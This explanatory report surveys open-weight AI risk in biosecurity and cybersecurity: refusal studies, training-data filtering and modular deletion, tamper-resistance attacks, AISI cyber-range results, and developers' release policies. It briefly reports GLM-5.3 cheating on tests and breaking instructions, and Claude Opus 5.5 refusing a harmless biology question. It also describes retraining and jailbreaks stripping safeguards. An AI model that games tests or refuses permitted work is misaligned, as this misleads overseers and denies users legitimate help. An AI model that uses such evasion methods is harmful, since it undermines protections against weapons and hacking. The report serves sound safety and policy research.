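Open-weight models also refuse dangerous questions less often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the strictest closed models refused almost every dangerous biology question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. A skilled adversary would remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so the difference matters mainly for people who use the model unmodified.

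Refusal rates can also mislead. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit by Peking University researchers, tested 32 language models with 631 requests concerning toxins and checked whether the output was biologically plausible and predicted by computer to be toxic. Most models complied freely, and in the worst case 50.7% of requests produced output that met both criteria. How often a model refused did not predict this figure, which depended mainly on how good the model was at biology. Because the toxicity was only predicted, the share of outputs that would work may differ from 50.7%.

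Open models that answer biology questions are also useful to honest scientists. In September 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) put a harmless question about preparing patient samples to several models and had a molecular biologist grade the reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro each scored 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question graded by one person is little evidence of overall ability, but strict safeguards on closed models give some biologists a reason to prefer open ones.

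### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

If an adversary can undo a model's refusals, a developer may do better to release a model that never learned the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. An automatic filter searched the training text for terms associated with hazardous biology. One version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

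The team measured the result with questions about biology that is related to weapons but is not itself dangerous. It had to discard many questions from the standard test, because a model could get 46% on it just by choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on hazardous-biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps.

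That is a large improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The team hopes obtaining good training material will be the main obstacle, since the data set and test it used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. How much this would slow a well-funded group is unknown.

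Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In the team's test, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when given passages that contained the answers. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. This failure matters less if the model only repeats a document the user could have found anyway. But a model may also explain the document or combine it with others, and a reading comprehension test does not measure how much that helps.

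Results from larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology data sets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were about what one would expect without these measures. Halving is much milder than near-complete removal, so the finding does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it suggests that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little without a measurement of how much hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

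Models trained on DNA and protein sequences have a similar problem. Their developers leave the sequences of dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton University's CITP, reports that harmful knowledge can persist and that common techniques can recover it. Even after filtering, a model may be able to infer some of this knowledge from related sequences.

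In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judge filtering more promising against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. They add that developers have a commercial reason to keep some abilities, such as programming. A company can remove specialised virology knowledge and lose few customers, so biology is the best case for filtering.

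### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make it unusable. One method, called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing when it deals with a hazardous subject. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous answers about as well as filtering, as long as nobody altered the weights. Further training quickly weakened it, even on material unrelated to biology. A business that adapts such a model could therefore disable the safeguard by accident.

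Circuit breaking helped where filtering was weakest, by making models bad at using hazardous information even when the question came with the answer. Models with both defences withstood several attacks better than models with only one, but no combination withstood an adversary who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Training models on false facts about hazardous biology brought no clear benefit over filtering and often increased the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

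### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of a model makes it less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. Most of the team works at the company AE Studio, and two members work at Anthropic.

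A method called GRAM adds several small modules to the main network and reserves each one for a sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network does so only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore ends up mainly in that module. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest.

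The team built models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, in which the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It measured success with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model needs to predict text on a subject as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has been lost, while 0.6 means that the tested model does only as well as an ordinary one did after 60% of its training.

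GRAM nearly matched separate filtered models. In a trial with children's stories, whose subjects were themes such as alien encounters, the average ratio on subjects the developer wanted to keep was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering. The gap between kept and deleted subjects widened as the models grew. GRAM did better than filtering when the team labelled only half of the training text by subject. The ratio on deleted subjects, where lower is better, was then 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. This could be valuable because no developer can identify every hazardous document among billions.

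The developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, but could still offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service. It would therefore give up less by publishing a safer version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

There is still little evidence that deletion would survive an attack. In their main tests, Roland and colleagues gave the adversary only about half a million tokens of training material, some 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an adversary with much more to recover part of the deleted ability. They do not know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Some abilities may also be too entangled with ordinary ones to separate. Their largest model was a tiny fraction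 of Kimi K3's size. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any model it sells, and is not sure it ever will.

### What a test before release can establish

Worst-case testing is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a company's own staff can turn a model into a capable assistant for biological attacks, the company has a strong reason to keep the weights private. If they fail, it has learned only that one team did not succeed with the budget and methods it had at the time. OpenAI's study was demanding because the company used its best training methods and assumed a wealthy adversary, but its result reflects the methods available in August 2025.

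Attackers keep improving after a model's weights are public. Wallace and colleagues assumed that a serious attacker would need considerable expertise in training models, but AI agents can increasingly do the training themselves. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once an agent can handle the engineering, tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's costs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models. A safeguard that withstands every attack in the developer's tests may therefore fail a year later against a less skilled attacker.

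The same progress affects closed models, but their developers can respond to it. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening when its external filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. OpenAI could have made the same correction after the launch, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

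A developer can partly compensate by leaving a margin. It could require the retrained model to fall far enough below the danger level that a year or two of better tools would not push it over. It could also publish the budget and methods its test assumed, so that others can judge when the result no longer holds. Repeating the test after publication is also worthwhile, because DNA suppliers and health agencies can use the results to decide what to prepare for. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and thought that continued safe releases would probably require new technical protections and a society better able to withstand attacks.

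Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether open models favour attackers or defenders. He worries that attackers will have a large advantage in biology, because developing and distributing a defence against a new pandemic takes years. Tests of a model can measure how much it helps each side, but not how quickly a country could detect an outbreak and vaccinate its population. A developer needs some estimate of that speed before it can say how much help is too much.

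## What open-weight models have changed in cyber security

Defenders can respond faster to hacking than to a pandemic, because a software company can sometimes write and deliver a fix within days. To plan their response, they need to know how soon attackers will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, tries to estimate this by measuring the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

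### How AISI measures the lag

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests. When a new open-weight model does about as well as an earlier closed one, the lag is the time between their release dates.

Some of the tests are narrow tasks that each need a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI used 70 of them for its comparison. The easiest 18 suit a technically trained person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 usually require ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

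AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with security weaknesses. On a range, a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from the narrow tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude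 model.

AISI treats the result from the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has failed to keep track of a long task. AISI did little to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest progress of closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

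Other estimates vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer lag of 6-7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models. The harder tests deserve more weight, because a test cannot reveal a gap between two models that can both do everything in it.

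### Kimi K3 and its successor

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind the leading models and still be much less capable. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 just before the company published the weights. One test was ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

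On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in and told it to attack.

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models therefore gave an actual attacker less of an advantage over Kimi K3 than the scores suggest.

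The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of such work for another developer to train its model on. If this hypothesis is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open-weight ones. Even so, Moonshot AI's next model soon caught up with a leading closed model.

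AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported tests on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 was among the most capable closed models when Anthropic released it in June. The table draws on Faisal's (2026) account of the results, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
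|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus software on every machine; the attacker starts inside | 3 full attacks in 10 attempts; average progress to step 20 of 23 | 2 full attacks in 10 attempts; average progress to step 19 of 23 |
| Harder version; the attacker starts outside without a password | 1 full attack in 10 attempts | No full attack; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | No full attack in 12 attempts | No full attack in 12 attempts |

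The two models performed about equally well on all three networks. With so few attempts, three successes against two is not evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot AI began selling access to the model about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, which fits AISI's July estimate, and released the weights about two weeks later.

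### What simulated networks leave out

AISI's new ranges have no security staff watching for intruders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm might lead someone to disconnect the machine under attack. The ranges also lack cloud services, and AISI planted an attack path in the two networks that Kimi K3.1 Pro broke into. AISI therefore cautions that success on the ranges does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

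The ranges may understate the danger because the model has to work alone, whereas a criminal could correct its mistakes and contribute stolen passwords or inside knowledge. A model that stalls at step 20 could still be very useful to someone who knows how to do the rest.

Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Organisations that already secure their networks well have more reason to worry about that forecast than about the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

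### Whether the predicted disaster happened

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from general sale. The company describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, and Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe once such abilities spread.

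GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August, was the first test of these predictions. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers judged that it shared Mythos Preview's strength at building complete attacks. In simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's separate assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Some of its test results should be interpreted with care, since *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also caught it breaking instructions.

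In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. On this view, an open-weight Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but it would have accelerated an existing trend rather than caused a sudden leap in risk.

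Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including the development platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Incident responders were reportedly strained, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. But Lambert noted that the trouble had so far stayed mostly with companies that run large digital products, and saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working.

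The most alarming predictions look exaggerated for a model of GLM-5.3's ability. But Lambert's argument assumes that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, which is uncertain. Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A month is also a short time to judge by, because victims may not discover or report an intrusion until much later.

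Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test. It performs comparably to Mythos 5, which is a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Its weights have been public only since November 2026, so it is too early to say that an open-weight model of this ability does little harm.

An Astral Codex Ten essay accepts that criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and may cause billions of dollars in damage. But it distinguishes hacking from dangers that society must prevent before they appear, such as an AI takeover, because society can see the damage from hacking and respond to it. That is a good reason to expect society to adapt, provided that the response does not depend on withdrawing the model.

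### The race between fixes and attacks

When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study the changed code to learn what was wrong and then target people who have not yet received the update. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the patch gap. In April 2026, Chmura predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would make more use of known flaws not yet fixed on users' machines.

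*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap in the Firefox browser. The group gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the browser came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on a user's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. The team presented the work as a security exercise, and the model did not refuse.

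The result has limits. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early trials, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Lambert points out that an attacker with a working program still has to reach victims. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

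Many users will be exposed if attackers need two days to exploit a flaw and updates take weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on recently fixed flaws, found a median of 19 days between a Firefox fix and its release. That is fast for the industry, since businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their own systems. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing fixes even sooner and keeping them private until they are ready for users.

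### Harm from open models and harm from AI

A rise in AI-assisted hacking is not necessarily due to open-weight models. GPT-5.5, a closed model, came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), it completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and defenders' head start was already shrinking faster than expected. Lambert's *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) discusses a series of cyberattacks in summer 2026 by models that were still in development, which the public could not have downloaded.

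The October disclosures are especially hard to attribute. A count of newly disclosed flaws does not show which model, if any, was used to find each flaw, or whether attackers had used it before a defender reported it. Anthropic and OpenAI both give defenders early access to closed models to search for flaws, so some of the increase probably comes from that work.

Reports of actual attacks are also mixed. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* lists a November 2026 report from Google about attackers who use stolen credentials for AI services. Such attackers may not need downloaded weights.

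Open-weight models give attackers privacy and lasting access, because no company can watch them or close their accounts. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that these matter more than having the most capable model. Criminal hacking involves many tasks, and a private assistant that is fairly good at most of them could let one person supervise several attacks at once. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using its own models this way.

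Anthropic could document those cases because the requests passed through its systems. Nobody has a comparable record for GLM-5.2 running on a criminal's own computers. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if attackers use open-weight ones just as often. A lack of public cases is weak evidence of how much harm open-weight models do.

Epoch AI's Firefox study shows that a downloadable model can now exploit the patch gap, which used to take considerable time and expertise or special access to a leading model. Closed models had this ability first, but the open-weight release made it available to people no company had vetted.

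### What defenders gain

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a 2026 breach that The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers that overstated.

The incident shows that an open-weight model can be useful in a real emergency. A security team can run it on its own machines, keep the evidence private, and remove any refusals that get in the way. Removing refusals matters because investigating an attack can look much like planning one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Lawfare describes as relaxing safeguards for people and companies that prove who they are, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

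Hugging Face argues more broadly in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that openness narrows the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both the same class of tools. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai makes a similar argument about smaller security teams and open-source software developers, and a July 2026 open letter supporting open weights also cites defenders' needs. Hugging Face and Z.ai both benefit when people use open-weight models, but the argument has some merit. Lawfare observes that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using these models to find bugs, and the network equipment company Cisco has published its own open-weight models for that purpose.

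Even with the same tools, defenders have more to do than attackers. An attacker needs one flaw on one machine, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get it installed everywhere. A better model speeds up finding and fixing flaws far more than it speeds up installing the fixes. Open-weight models will probably help defenders most where updates install automatically, and least in hospitals, factories, and other places with old equipment that is difficult to update.

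### Using the lag to prepare

If attackers get a new ability some months after closed developers do, defenders can use those months to find and fix the flaws it would expose. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose. It gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, instead of selling it to everyone, so that they could search important software for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Just under five months passed between the announcement in April and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

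The figure of 10,000 counts vulnerabilities found, so it does not show how many fixes had reached users by late August. Five months is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but it may be too short for a business that needs months to install a fix, particularly when thousands of fixes arrive at once.

Restricted access also excludes most of the people who have systems to defend. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls Anthropic's approach excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Anthropic planned to admit about 70 more companies, but the White House reportedly opposed the expansion. A wider programme protects more organisations directly but makes it more likely that someone will leak or misuse the access.

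Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed the same idea on a much shorter schedule. Z.ai published the weights only two weeks after partners first got access, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach a release, so even if the partners had found and fixed a flaw on the first day, many users might still have lacked the update when attackers could download the model.

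## What each leading developer publishes, and what it gains

Z.ai could have given its security partners more than two weeks with GLM-5.3, but that would have delayed whatever it gains by publishing the model. How much a company gains from publishing depends on how it earns money. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, so it benefits when more people run them. Anthropic sells access to its models and would have little left to sell if it published their weights.

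At the end of 2026 the leading developers' practices are roughly these:

| Developer | What it publishes | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No Claude model | Subscriptions and paid access |
| OpenAI | Two smaller models (gpt-oss, 2025) | Subscriptions and paid access |
| Google | Smaller models (Gemma), but not Gemini | Advertising, cloud services, paid access |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but not Muse Wonder | Advertising, with paid access a newer business |
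| Nvidia | Nemotron models | Chips |
| Microsoft | Small models (Phi) | Software and cloud services |
| Mistral | Many of its models | Paid access and work for businesses |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Subscriptions and paid access |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Their leading models | Paid access |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models | Online retail and cloud services |

### Companies that sell access

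A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training has to recover the money. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by charging for use of their models, and Google does so in part. Business customers usually pay for each input and output token. OpenAI sells models at several prices, and in September 2026 it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the per-token price of its stronger model, Astra.

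If OpenAI published Astra's weights, hosting companies could offer the same model for a little more than the cost of running it, since they would have no training costs to recover. Competitors could also copy or adapt the technology. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) gives this loss of competitive edge as the reason most leading companies keep their models private.

Anthropic depends on paid access more than OpenAI or Google, which both publish the weights of weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that businesses keep paying its premium prices despite complaints about cost and restrictions. In May 2026 the company reached a valuation of $965 billion, and it is preparing to go public. That valuation rests on the assumption that customers will still have to come to Anthropic for its models.

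Publishing a small model costs OpenAI or Google much less than publishing their strongest one, because few customers would accept it in place of the strongest paid model. A small model also reaches users that a paid service cannot, such as hospitals with private records. It gets programmers used to the company's tools, and some may later pay for a stronger model.

All three companies have frontier safety frameworks that make it hard to publish a dangerous model, whatever the business case. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, it applied stricter protections under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, including security against theft of the weights. A company that must protect weights from theft cannot also offer them for download. Google DeepMind's framework likewise calls for stronger security around the weights of more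 dangerous models.

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and the company published gpt-oss only after concluding that a retrained copy stayed below High. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and several of them would stop working if the weights were published. Its safety rules and commercial interest therefore both favour selling access to Astra and publishing only weaker models.

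### Meta's changes of course

Meta began publishing its Llama models in February 2023, but its commitment to openness was always conditional. In a submission to the US government, Meta (2024) described open source as part of its "corporate DNA" but added that it was "not dogmatic". Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source necessary for a positive AI future, but he also said on a podcast that publishing models might become unsafe if their capabilities changed enough.

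Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama* describes alarm among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. It also notes that Meta was testing a private API, which would let it compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

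In August 2026 Meta changed course again. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, together with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). According to SiliconANGLE, Meta had not released an open model for more than a year. Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2, five days after launching it as a closed model (Patience 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

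Zuckerberg makes a political case in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He also warns that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign models get ahead. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

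Meta returned only partly to openness. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it published Muse Spark Open but kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on Artificial Analysis' general index by about one point. If so, Meta offered the model as a closed product for about ten weeks before letting others host it.

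### Meta's rules for publishing weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which dates from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it to one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Meta may release it.
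- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one of them. Meta may release it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to moderate.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to a catastrophe, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta cannot prevent. Meta may continue development only if it can keep the risk acceptable.

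Meta's 2026 framework improves on its 2025 version, under which each of two equally dangerous models could avoid a higher risk rating because the other existed. The new framework still has a uniqueness test at the critical level, but a model can count as High even if a competitor has published one just as dangerous. Meta also asks whether people could achieve the same outcome with existing tools, without general-purpose AI. That baseline is fixed, so on paper Meta has avoided the gradual escalation that a moving baseline allows.

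Meta plans stricter tests for models whose weights it might publish. It says it will train such a model further in the dangerous field to find an upper limit on what it could do, and will assume an adversary who can retrain it. For a closed model, Meta assumes the adversary can only send requests and try to jailbreak it.

Meta rates a model's cybersecurity risk as Moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each puzzle. A model that does better needs tests on realistic targets, and Meta treats its risk as High until those tests are finished. The rating stays High if, for example, the model completes an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

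The biology rules are harder to apply to open weights. Meta's example of acceptable safeguards is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in SecureBio's BioTIER test, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. But someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Since Meta says safeguards must withstand the adversaries it expects for each kind of release, refusals alone cannot make a High-risk model safe to publish. Read strictly, the framework lets Meta publish only models whose risk is moderate before any safeguards, unless it finds a safeguard that survives retraining.

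Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework and had received additional safety training. Meta included detailed results in the documentation published with the weights, but said the full evaluation report would come later. Outsiders therefore could not study the complete evidence until it was too late to affect the decision to release the model. Meta still disclosed more than it did in 2025, when, as Özcan and colleagues point out, it released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its framework.

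The framework leaves the final decision to Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk, both of whom work for a company that wants to release models. In August 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases met them. That could be a useful check if the board is willing to stop a commercially important release.

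### How Meta gains from giving models away

Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, although it would for a company that sells access to its models. Meta can therefore damage its competitors' business at little cost to its own.

Suppose a closed model costs $4 per million tokens to run and its developer charges $10, using the difference to pay for training. Meta then publishes a model that is nearly as good and costs the same to run. Any hosting company can offer it for $5 and make a profit. The closed developer has to lower its price or lose customers who would be satisfied with Meta's model, and either way it has less to spend on training its next model.

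Releasing open weights becomes more expensive for Meta as it starts to sell access to its models. Zuckerberg plans free versions of Meta's AI tools for billions of people and an auction in which heavier users bid for computing power. The Muse Wonder models could bring in revenue this way, and Meta has kept them closed.

Developers who build on a company's models are valuable to it even if they pay nothing. They write software that works with the models, find faults in them and train future employees to use them. Llama gave Meta this kind of influence, although competitors earned more from selling access. Patience calls Meta's open releases a distribution strategy for hardware that the company doesn't control. Meta has no large computer or phone business, but it can get open models onto Apple's computers and machines with AMD or Nvidia chips without negotiating for a place there.

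Muse Spark Open was also easier to give away because Meta would have struggled to charge much for it as a standalone product. Lambert places it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already free to download. By publishing it, Meta could claim to have the strongest American open-weight model and support its argument to Washington that the United States needs better open models to compete with China. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after disappointing releases and reassure its investors.

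Meta can still earn money from Muse Spark Open, because any company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate licence to deploy it. Others must display "Built with Muse" on their products and accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert says that other prominent open-weight developers also set revenue limits so they can negotiate a share of what hosting companies earn. He expects many users to ignore the conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The licence may therefore bring in money from large, visible companies, but it will do little to restrain criminals.

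### Nvidia, Microsoft and the market around open models

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and it can treat the cost of training them as a way of creating customers for its chips. Free models increase demand for chips because someone has to buy or rent the hardware to run them, and Nvidia makes more of those chips than anyone else. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July 2026 open letter in support of open weights.

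Nvidia profits from both open and closed models, since both run on its chips. But if a few closed developers dominated the market, Nvidia would depend on a few very large buyers, some of which, including Google, design their own chips. Thousands of businesses running open-weight models would be a more reliable source of sales. Nvidia also benefits from other companies' open-weight releases, so it has a direct interest in how freely Meta or Moonshot AI publishes.

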